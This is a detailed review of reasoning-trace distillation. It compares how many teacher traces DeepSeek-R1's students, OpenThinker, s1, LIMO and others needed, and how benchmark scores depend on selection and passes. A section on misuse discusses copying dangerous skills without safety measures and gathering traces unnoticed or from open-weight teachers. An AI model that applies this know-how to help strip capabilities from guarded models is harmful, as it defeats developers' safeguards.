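# How many reasoning traces it takes to distil a skill into a small open model

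## What reasoning-trace distillation is and how its data needs are counted

Distillation is training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do this routinely because a small student costs much less to run than its teacher and can keep a good part of the teacher's ability. The students in this literature are mostly open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and retrain.

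Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. A trace often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Reasoning-trace distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's trace along with the answer, in the hope that the student will then write useful traces of its own on new problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company's account of its first widely used reasoning model, prints one such trace in full. After some algebra, the problem comes down to finding a positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The model then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and goes through the derivation again line by line. Next it calls the square m² and rewrites the condition as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 is 17², the two factors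 can only be 1 and 289, or 17 and 17. The model discards 17 and 17 because that pair would make n zero. The other pair gives n² = 144, so n = 12 and m = 145. Before answering, the model puts 12 back into the formula and gets 20,736 + 289 = 21,025, which is 145². A textbook would cut all this to three lines, leaving out the rechecking, the discarded pair and the final check, which trace distillation keeps.

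### How a student learns from a trace

The training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): further training of an existing model to predict a set of example responses, token by token. Each example pairs a problem with the teacher's trace and answer. The student reads the problem and the first part of the teacher's text, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and charges a penalty equal to minus its logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The program then shifts the student's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and moves on. For a problem x and a teacher's response y of T tokens, the loss is

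$$L = -\Big[\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

where P is the probability that the student, with its current parameters, gives to a token, and the symbols after the bar are the text it has read up to that point. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the same sum in a more compact notation. As is usual, they leave the tokens of the problem itself out of the sum, so the student learns to write solutions and not to write problems.

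Under this formula, a trace of 5,000 tokens provides 5,000 separate predictions to train on, so "a thousand examples" can mean five million predictions. The formula measures how closely the student matches the teacher's text, not whether that text is correct or useful for teaching. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace with missing steps, padding or unfamiliar phrasing can be a poor target for a given student even when its final answer is correct.

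### How researchers score the student

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guesses are almost always wrong. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. It is easier than AIME 2024, and good student models now score above 90% on it. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which require scientific knowledge as well as deduction. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

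The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Because models answer with some randomness, evaluators estimate it from k attempts at each problem:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where p_i is 1 if the i-th attempt is correct and 0 if it is not; they then average over the problems. DeepSeek-AI used 64 attempts per problem for AIME and GPQA. The repetition removes the luck of a single draw, but it does not make the test any longer. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and for a student that scores around half, the choice of those particular 30 problems leaves a standard error of up to nine points. A gap of three or four points between two students on AIME 2024 is thin evidence of anything.

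Some scores with similar names are more lenient than pass@1. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and cons@64 takes a majority vote over 64 attempts. R1 itself scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 by pass@1, 86.7% by cons@64 and 90.0% by pass@64.

A model's training data may also have included test questions. DeepSeek-AI removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledges that this method cannot catch paraphrased questions.

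### Answers only, and reinforcement learning

The obvious alternative to training on traces is to train on final answers alone, which uses far fewer tokens. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared the two on question sets ranging from school arithmetic to medical examinations, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. A student with 9 billion parameters scored 86.2% overall when trained on full traces and 78.1% when trained on answers only. A student with 0.8 billion scored 52.8% and 39.0%. The gap grew much wider when all the parameters were retrained, but this was because the 9-billion student trained on answers ran on to the length limit in nearly every response, and a model that does not stop scores badly regardless of its ability. Even the LoRA comparison is not quite equal, since traces give the student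 more tokens to train on and also teach it to spend more computation on each question.

Reinforcement learning needs no written-out solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI built R1's predecessor this way, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method worked less well on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 training steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts. A student built on the same base model and trained on about 800,000 of R1's outputs reached 72.6%. The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the work of training the teacher. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI Act II*, a survey of reasoning methods, that distillation relies on teachers that gained their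 skill through reinforcement learning. A low trace count therefore means that little data is needed to copy a skill that another model already has.

### Sample efficiency is a curve

Sample efficiency is how much a student's performance rises for a given number of training traces. The natural way to express it is a learning curve, with the number of traces n along the bottom and the score up the side. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it in terms of error. Let S_n be a training set of n examples, A the training method, and R the average error of the resulting model on new cases. The curve is then

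$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right]$$

the error averaged over many possible training sets of that size, because any one set may be unusually lucky or unlucky. They recommend a logarithmic axis for n where gains are small but real; the question then becomes how much the score rises each time the number of traces doubles.

A result like "a thousand traces gave 50%" is one point on such a curve. It doesn't show how well the student did before training, whether five hundred traces would have done as well, or whether ten thousand would have done much better. Viering and Loog also show that the curves of two methods can cross, so the method that does better with little data can do worse with plenty, and that performance sometimes falls as data is added.

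In a trace-distillation experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on mathematics traces from either a weak teacher (0.6 billion parameters) or a stronger one (8 billion). They made 16 passes over the data each time and averaged the student's accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. With 400 traces, the student scored 20.6% with the weak teacher and 26.1% with the strong one. With 1,600 traces, it scored 20.8% and 35.5%. The gap between teachers grew from 5.5 to 14.7 percentage points, so testing only at 400 traces would have understated how much the teacher mattered.

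The textbook curve assumes that the n examples are drawn at random, but s1, a well-known 2025 student model, was trained on roughly one thousand traces deliberately selected from a larger pool. Selected and random samples of the same size lie on different curves, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from one to the other.

### What the word "samples" hides

Papers use "number of samples" or "number of examples" for at least five different quantities, which can differ from one another by a factor of ten or more.

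The number in a paper's title or abstract is normally the training-set size, the number of traces on which the student finally trains. The harvest size is the number first collected from the teacher. The two differ because of rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping only those that pass a check. DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept the correct ones. Its 800,000 training examples consist of these and some 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning. Griot and colleagues put about 311,000 questions to their larger teacher, asked again where the answer was wrong, and ended with 283,335 usable traces. Their loss was small because most of the questions were easy. The teacher succeeded on 99.0% of one arithmetic set and on 68.2% of GPQA Diamond.

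If a fraction p of the teacher's attempts is correct and a curator keeps a fraction q of the correct ones, a training set of n traces requires about n/(pq) attempts. With illustrative values of p = 0.7 and q = 0.05, a thousand traces require nearly 29,000 attempts. Filtering for correctness also requires an answer key, which competition mathematics has but much of practical science lacks.

Tokens per trace vary about as much. In DeepSeek-AI's data, the average mathematics example has 6,094 tokens and the average general one has 1,420. Griot and colleagues found that their teacher model wrote about 1,750 characters for an easy arithmetic problem and 18,734 for a GPQA Diamond question, so a thousand traces on hard science questions may contain ten times as much text as a thousand on easy arithmetic. DeepSeek-AI's whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, while a thousand traces of the same average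 length would have 5.4 million.

The number of passes over the data, called epochs, also varies. DeepSeek-AI trained for two or three epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the total number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct traces, so using fewer traces meant repeating each one more often. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Distinct traces | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
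|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter student did more than twice as well when trained on 400 traces for 128 passes as on 51,200 traces for one pass, partly because it learned to finish its responses. It finished only 24% of them within the length limit after a single pass, but about 89% after 32 passes. The single-pass student scored 11.5% on GPQA, well below chance, which is hard to explain unless many of its responses never reached an answer. The smaller student's performance peaked at eight passes and then fell. The table shows that a trace count means little without a pass count, but not that 400 traces are as informative as 51,200.

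What the student learned before fine-tuning is the hardest of the five to measure, and probably the most important. Xia and colleagues report that gains from long traces differ widely between base models. They cite work in which students of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long traces and learned better from shorter reasoning, apparently because they knew too little about the subject. The effect of size is not settled, because the 0.8-billion-parameter student of Griot and colleagues did best on full-length traces, though only slightly better than on shortened ones.

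This rests on a distinction between elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out an ability or knowledge the student already holds from earlier training, and knowledge acquisition, in which it teaches the student new facts or procedures. There is no reason to expect the two to need similar numbers of traces, and a benchmark score alone is not enough to tell which of them took place.

Earlier training may even have included reasoning traces. DeepSeek-AI says that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had probably absorbed some of their knowledge that way. For one experiment, the company used a base model from August 2024, released before the first reasoning model, to be sure that it had not been trained on reasoning models' output. Anyone who fine-tunes a more recent base model on a thousand traces doesn't know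 how many it has already seen.

### Why the count matters for misuse

Someone who wants a model with a dangerous skill but cannot build one might try to copy the skill from a model that has it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the concern that the copy may reproduce the original's capabilities without its safety measures. According to the brief, how capable the copy becomes depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training.

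If the teacher runs on a company's servers, a few thousand traces are easier to gather unnoticed than a few million, and AI companies have already reported harvesting campaigns. Harvest size matters here because the company sees every request, including those whose outputs the copier later discards. A training set of a thousand traces may have required many more requests. If the teacher is an open-weight model, as R1 is, the copier can run it privately, without its developer seeing any requests. The number of traces then matters only because each one adds to the cost, and what the copier can achieve is limited by how much the teacher knows and how much of that a small student can learn.

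## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and other large-scale releases

When DeepSeek-AI released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on reasoning traces. Most later work on trace distillation compares its models with these six, and several teams set out to match them with public data. DeepSeek-AI trained all six on the same set of about 800,000 examples, so the results show how much depends on the student, but very little about how many traces a student needs.

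### How DeepSeek-AI made the examples

DeepSeek-AI sampled the traces from an intermediate model, not the finished R1. To make this model, it fine-tuned its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand "cold-start" examples and then put it through a first stage of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the intermediate model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, a little below the final R1.

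DeepSeek-AI filtered out wrong answers with fixed rules where these were enough, and otherwise had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the response with a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, three quarters of the final set. The other 200,000 cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek-AI took many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. It doesn't report how many responses it discarded, so the number originally generated is unknown.

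The exact total is 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code. Only 10,124, or 1.3%, are questions in science and related subjects. The imbalance is even greater in tokens, with about 50 million for science and 2.4 billion for mathematics.

### Six students, one dataset

DeepSeek-AI trained the students by supervised fine-tuning alone. It expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores substantially, but left that to others because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. The table gives pass@1 scores in percent. The models in its last two rows are not among the six releases and are included for comparison.

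| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B), same examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Intermediate model that wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 |

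The 671-billion-parameter row comes from a step in building R1 itself, when DeepSeek-AI went back to its base model and fine-tuned it on the same examples, in effect making it a seventh student. All seven students were trained on the same data, and their GPQA scores range from 33.8% to 71.2%. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student comes within a point and a half of the model that generated its traces, but on GPQA it is almost nine points behind. The larger students have very similar scores on MATH-500.

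The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, well above two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%). On GPQA it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 65.0%. So a model this small could learn a good deal of competition mathematics from the traces, but it stayed far behind on questions that also require knowledge of scientific facts.

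The 32-billion-parameter student probably already knew most of the graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology it needed, and the traces taught it to work through problems using that knowledge. Ten thousand science examples seem too few to have taught it those subjects. DeepSeek-AI's results can't confirm this, since they include no scores for the students before they were trained on the traces. The differences between rows are also not due to size alone, because the two smallest Qwen students started from versions that their developer had already specialized in mathematics.

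### Distilling into a 32-billion model or running reinforcement learning on it

Qwen2.5-32B scored more than 25 points higher on AIME 2024 after distillation than after reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller on the other tests. The distilled model scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the reinforcement-learning model scored 91.6% and 55.0%.

This is good evidence that, for someone with access to a strong teacher, copying it is the better use of effort. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), an account of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports a similar result for a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 after its own reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 86.2% when it was trained instead on traces from the trillion-parameter model, close to the 89.1% that its teacher had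 reached at that stage.

DeepSeek-AI tried only one reinforcement learning recipe on one 32-billion-parameter model, so the comparison does not prove that the method is poor for small models. A better recipe might have closed part of the gap. Distillation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. AceReason, a 7-billion-parameter model, began as DeepSeek's distilled student of that size and then went through reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) measured both models on AIME 2024. AceReason scored 71.0% and the distilled student 51.3%, so the traces had not brought the student near its limit. DeepSeek-AI distilled only with the full dataset, so its result does not show whether 80,000 traces, or 8,000, would also have beaten reinforcement learning.

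### OpenThinker and the OpenThoughts datasets

DeepSeek-AI released its distilled models but did not release their training data at the time. OpenThoughts, a project of several universities and companies, set out to build an equivalent dataset in public. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes an early result. The team collected R1's answers to 173,000 questions and checked them, using test cases for code and a language model as judge for mathematics. About 114,000 traces, roughly two-thirds, passed. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for three epochs.

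OpenThinker-32B was trained on a seventh as much data as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Its model card, *OpenThinker-32B*, gives it 66.0% on AIME 2024 against 76.7% for DeepSeek's student, but puts it ahead on GPQA Diamond by 61.6% to 57.6%. The team's card for its next model, *OpenThinker2-32B*, lists the same two students, scored with the same software. There, DeepSeek's student has a GPQA Diamond score eight points higher than on the first card and leads by 65.8% to 63.5%.

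The larger study by Guha and colleagues took the making of a dataset apart step by step. They ran more than a thousand experiments, usually generating 31,600 examples in some particular way, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and comparing the results. Several findings bear on how to count traces:

- Asking the teacher for many answers to the same question works well, and can enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold. At sixteen answers each, 1.2 million examples need only 75,000 questions, though the teacher still has to write every trace.
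- None of their methods for filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement. Bespoke Labs had found earlier that keeping the traces that failed the check could harm the student. If the later finding holds, a harvest need not be much larger than the training set.
- QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the developer of Qwen, was a better teacher than R1 although it scored lower on the target benchmarks.

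They also compared sources of questions. The best set of mathematics questions produced a student that averaged 45.6% on the two science tests, and the best set of science questions produced one that averaged 45.3%. At this scale, then, science traces taught the student no more about answering science questions than mathematics traces did, which matters for anyone who wants to infer scientific skill from these benchmarks. Part of the explanation is that one of the tests, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam that includes mathematics. The result still fits the idea that the traces mostly taught a way of working and that the facts were already in the student.

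### How much each tenfold increase bought

If a student scores s₁ with n₁ traces and s₂ with n₂, the gain per tenfold increase in data is

$$g = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_{10}(n_2 / n_1)}$$

The OpenThoughts releases allow this calculation at two student sizes. The 32-billion-parameter scores come from the *OpenThinker2-32B* model card, which also includes s1.1, a later version of s1, which was trained on a thousand traces. The 7-billion-parameter scores come from Guha and colleagues, who list four generations of students. All gains are in percentage points.

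| Student size | Traces | AIME 2024 | Gain per tenfold | GPQA Diamond | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1,000 → 114,000 | 59.3 → 68.0 | 4 | 62.0 → 63.5 | 0.7 |
| 32B | 114,000 → 1 million | 68.0 → 76.7 | 9 | 63.5 → 64.1 | 0.6 |
| 7B | 17,000 → 114,000 | 14.3 → 29.3 | 18 | 31.8 → 44.1 | 15 |
| 7B | 114,000 → 1 million | 29.3 → 60.7 | 33 | 44.1 → 47.0 | 3 |

The larger student already scored 59% with a thousand traces and gained modestly with more. The smaller one needed far more traces. Guha and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0% on AIME 2024 before any of this training, so 17,000 traces had not improved its score on that test. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter student's score rose by two points with a thousandfold increase in data, well within the error of a 198-question test.

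These slopes are rough estimates. On the earlier card, s1.1 scores 64.7% and OpenThinker-32B 66.0%, which would make the first gain in the table 0.6 points per tenfold increase in traces instead of 4. The s1.1 set was also carefully selected, while the larger sets are broad collections, so their scores lie on different learning curves. Each generation of OpenThoughts changed both the number and the sources of its questions.

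The fourth generation shows how much changes other than dataset size can matter. OpenThinker3-7B trained on 1.2 million examples, only a fifth more than its predecessor, but its score rose from 60.7% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.0% to 53.7% on GPQA. Guha and colleagues had switched the teacher to QwQ-32B and rebuilt the rest of the recipe based on their experiments. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on AM, a public set of 1.4 million examples, but it scored only 28.3% on AIME 2024.

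Guha and colleagues plotted learning curves by training that one base model on datasets ranging from about a thousand examples to about a million. OpenThoughts3 outperformed the other public datasets across these scales, including the small hand-picked ones. In their headline comparison, they report a 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond, but they measured that student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek-AI reports 49.1%. Measured against DeepSeek-AI's figure, the lead is less than five points.

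NVIDIA used an even larger dataset for Nemotron-Nano-8B, a Llama-based model trained on 3.9 million examples with added reinforcement learning. In tests by Guha and colleagues, it averaged 53.2% over twelve benchmarks, while OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3% after training on less than a third as many examples. A student model from OpenR1, another public project, was trained on only 350,000 examples and scored 58.9% on GPQA Diamond, higher than either of the other two. NVIDIA later trained its OpenReasoning-Nemotron students on millions of traces from a newer version of R1, so here too both the teacher and the number of traces changed.

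### Ring-Zero's 100,000 traces against DeepSeek's 800,000

Tang and colleagues make the strongest claim about sample efficiency among the large releases. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which DeepSeek-AI had also used as students, on 100,000 traces from their own trillion-parameter model. Their Qwen student scored 78.4 and their Llama student 74.5, compared with the 72.6 and 70.0 they report for the corresponding DeepSeek students. They do not name the benchmark in their text, but the DeepSeek figures are identical to the published AIME 2024 scores.

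The researchers credit the result to the quality of their traces, which divide a solution into clearly marked steps, and describe the sample efficiency as vastly superior. Their experiment can't separate the effect of trace quality from the other differences. The new teacher is much stronger. It scored between 89% and 94% on AIME 2024 at different stages of training, compared with 74% for the model that wrote DeepSeek's traces. Only about half of DeepSeek's examples are mathematics. If all of the new traces are, the ratio of mathematics examples is closer to four to one than eight to one. The lead of 5.8 points on AIME 2024 is also small, equal to fewer than two problems out of thirty.

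More importantly, Tang and colleagues did not train a student on 100,000 of DeepSeek's traces as a control. Without that run, nobody knows whether DeepSeek's students needed all 800,000, though the OpenThinker scores suggest they may have needed far fewer.

Large-scale releases leave little doubt that reasoning skill transfers through traces, to students from different developers and of very different sizes. But they generally don't show the minimum number of traces needed, because a team that wants the best possible model has no reason to stop adding data once the model is good enough, or to publish a weaker model trained on less. Finding the minimum requires an experiment that shrinks the dataset while keeping the student and teacher the same.

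### Small open reasoning models in 2026

By the middle of 2026, competition mathematics no longer separated the leading models well. Tang and colleagues list AIME 2026 scores of 98.3% for GPT-5.5 and 96.4% for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Their student model, which has 104 billion parameters but uses only 7.4 billion for any one token, reached 78.0% through distillation.

The small students from 2025 do badly on agentic benchmarks, which have since become central. These tests require a model to carry out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (June 2026) includes average scores on a group of them for several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6% and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student 0.5%, although both solve at least half of the problems on AIME 2024.

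The training data probably explains this. Nearly all of DeepSeek-AI's examples are a single question with a single response, and the company acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, so its students had little opportunity to learn agentic tasks from the traces. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of similar size built for agentic tasks, averaged 26.0% on the same tests, so size alone is not the obstacle.

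## Models trained on about a thousand selected traces

Around the time of R1's release, several small teams began to ask how few traces were enough. Most fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that does not normally write long reasoning traces. Because they started from the same model, their results are easier to compare than those of the large releases.

### How s1 reduced 59,029 questions to 1,000

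The best known of these models is *s1*. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 collections. About half were mathematics problems from websites. The rest included past AIME papers, science olympiads, law-school admission tests and 182 problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability. The team gave every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model and saved its trace and answer.

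They then filtered for quality, difficulty and diversity. For quality, they removed questions on which the Gemini service had returned an error, leaving 54,116, and then badly formatted ones, leaving 51,581. For difficulty, they had two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt each question and dropped any that either model solved, leaving 24,496. For diversity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject, and a program repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it. The odds of drawing a question halved with each step down from the longest trace to the shortest, so the program nearly always took one of the few longest traces in the subject.

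The final set covers 50 subjects and averages about 4,700 tokens per trace. The team took 384 examples directly from three sources they trusted (AIME, MATH and the part of GPQA outside the Diamond set), and the rest came from the random draw.

A Claude model compared the traces with reference answers and graded only 53.6% as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Other teams have since tested this choice directly.

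### What the thousand traces achieved

After five passes over this set, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The team scored one attempt per problem, so on AIME the student went from solving 8 problems to solving 15. Other teams, most of which averaged over many attempts, measured the untrained model at 16.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, so the real gain may be larger.

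The team raised the scores further without more training, using a technique they call budget forcing. When the model was about to end its trace, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work. This raised the scores to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The gain levelled off after about six additions of "Wait", and too many sent the model into loops.

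To test the selection, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other subsets of the pool. They capped thinking at about 30,000 tokens for these runs, which is why s1's GPQA score is a point higher here.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected by all three criteria (s1) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
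| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Another set, the 1,000 longest traces, scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, more than s1 itself, but did worse on MATH-500.

The comparison between the last two rows is the main evidence that a thousand traces can replace 59,000. On AIME, the difference is one problem out of thirty. The team calculated a 95% interval for this difference by redrawing the test questions at random 10,000 times and comparing the two models on each draw. The interval runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so training on the full set could be anywhere from four problems worse than training on the selected thousand to six problems better. The experiment found no clear benefit from the other 58,000 traces, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

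The advantage of selection over chance is also uncertain. s1 solved four more AIME problems than the model trained on a random thousand traces, and on the other two tests the 95% intervals for the difference reach zero. The team drew only one random set, and another might have done better or worse. It is clearer that the evenly spread set did poorly. On AIME, the interval for its difference from s1 runs from 10 to 40 points lower, and the model trained on it scored the same as the student did before training.

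The traces also had to be complete. When the team capped examples at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, the student scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0%. It also wrote traces three times as long, apparently because it had seen too few examples of how a trace ends and an answer begins.

### A harvest of 59,000

s1 was trained on 1,000 traces, selected from about 59,000 that Gemini had generated. The questions were chosen partly by the length of their traces, so the traces had to be generated first. At the pool's average of 3,600 tokens per trace, Gemini generated roughly 210 million tokens of reasoning, and the student was trained on 4.7 million of them.

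Running the difficulty filter first would have cut the number of questions sent to Gemini to fewer than 30,000, since the filter uses only the two Qwen models and the reference answers. But requesting only a thousand traces would have produced something like the random set, which raised the AIME 2024 score by 10 points, while the selected thousand raised it by 23.

However, once someone has published the selected questions, others can reuse them without repeating the selection. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues used R1 to generate new traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained a second student, s1.1, on them. They collected only as many traces as they trained on. Without budget forcing, s1.1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 60.6% on GPQA Diamond. For a skill with no published list of good questions, the selection still has to be done.

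### LIMO's 817 examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same student on even fewer examples, 817 mathematics problems with solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, although the training set contained only mathematics.

Those 817 were selected from a much larger pool than s1's. Ye and colleagues began with "tens of millions" of problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then had stronger models, including R1 and DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, attempt each remaining problem several times, and kept the problems that even these models often failed to solve.

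Some of LIMO's solutions were official answers, and human experts wrote others. The rest came from R1, from DeepSeek's distilled student, and from the Qwen student and several fine-tuned variants of it. The team kept the correct solutions, studied what the good ones had in common, and used written rules and a language model to choose one for each problem. They don't report how many solutions were generated.

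A mid-2025 revision of the paper allows a rough minimum estimate of how many attempts the selection required. According to an online summary, *LIMO LessisMoreforReasoning*, the team had DeepSeek's distilled student attempt each remaining problem 32 times and kept the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times. That is 68,000 attempts on the kept problems alone, or 85 for each of the 800 examples in the revised set, and most of them served only to measure difficulty.

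Another summary of the revised *LIMO* paper gives AIME 2024 scores of 57.5% with 400 examples and 63.3% with 800, and reports diminishing returns beyond that. The first 400 examples raised the score by 41 points and the next 400 by less than six.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues skipped the elaborate selection and took 500 problems at random from past AIME exams. They had R1 write the solutions and trained the student on them. The student scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, within six points of LIMO. A similar set of 500 easy problems produced a score about 16 points lower. Choosing hard problems that resemble the test thus achieved most of LIMO's result, and may have required generating little more than 500 traces.

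The quality of the solutions mattered about as much as the difficulty of the problems. For another set of 500 problems, the team sorted the available solutions into five grades by how well they explained their steps and checked their work. Students trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than those trained on the worst.

Ye and colleagues also claim that LIMO outperforms models trained on a hundred times more data, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained the same student on the 114,000 OpenThoughts traces and measured 50.2% on AIME 2024 and 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, where the student had scored higher before the training. The OpenThoughts team had measured 66.0% and 61.6% with the same student and data. By those figures, the model trained on OpenThoughts scores nine points higher than LIMO on AIME and five points lower on GPQA. In the other comparison,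 training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples lowered the AIME score to 6.5%, but these examples are ordinary worked solutions without the long checking and backtracking of a reasoning model. This result shows that the kind of example matters, but it doesn't show that a large number of reasoning traces is useless.

### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

Two slightly earlier projects used about 17,000 examples each. One was *Sky-T1*, by the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, which took its traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. The team discarded wrong answers and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the traces in a tidier format. The student's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA Diamond.

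Most of those examples were unnecessary for the mathematics. In an earlier run, NovaSky trained the student on only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Adding programming examples lowered the score to 36.7%, and the team had to add harder mathematics and programming problems to restore it. The student trained on the larger set was also good at programming, but no better at AIME.

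Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* followed the same recipe with R1 as the teacher. It scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, 20 points above Sky-T1. Besides changing the teacher, Bespoke Labs left the traces in their original form and replaced the program that checked mathematics answers. The old checker often rejected correct solutions because it failed to find the answer in them. With the new one, the share of solutions kept rose from 25% to 73%.

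The table lists the scores that each team reports for its own 32-billion-parameter student, without budget forcing.

| Model | Training-set size | Source of solutions | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | Several models and people | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 56.8 |
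| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |

Of the models trained on R1's traces, the one with 17 times as many traces solved two more AIME problems but scored slightly lower on GPQA. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos were trained on equal numbers of traces, yet their AIME results differed by six problems. In this range, the source and condition of the traces seem to have mattered more than their number.

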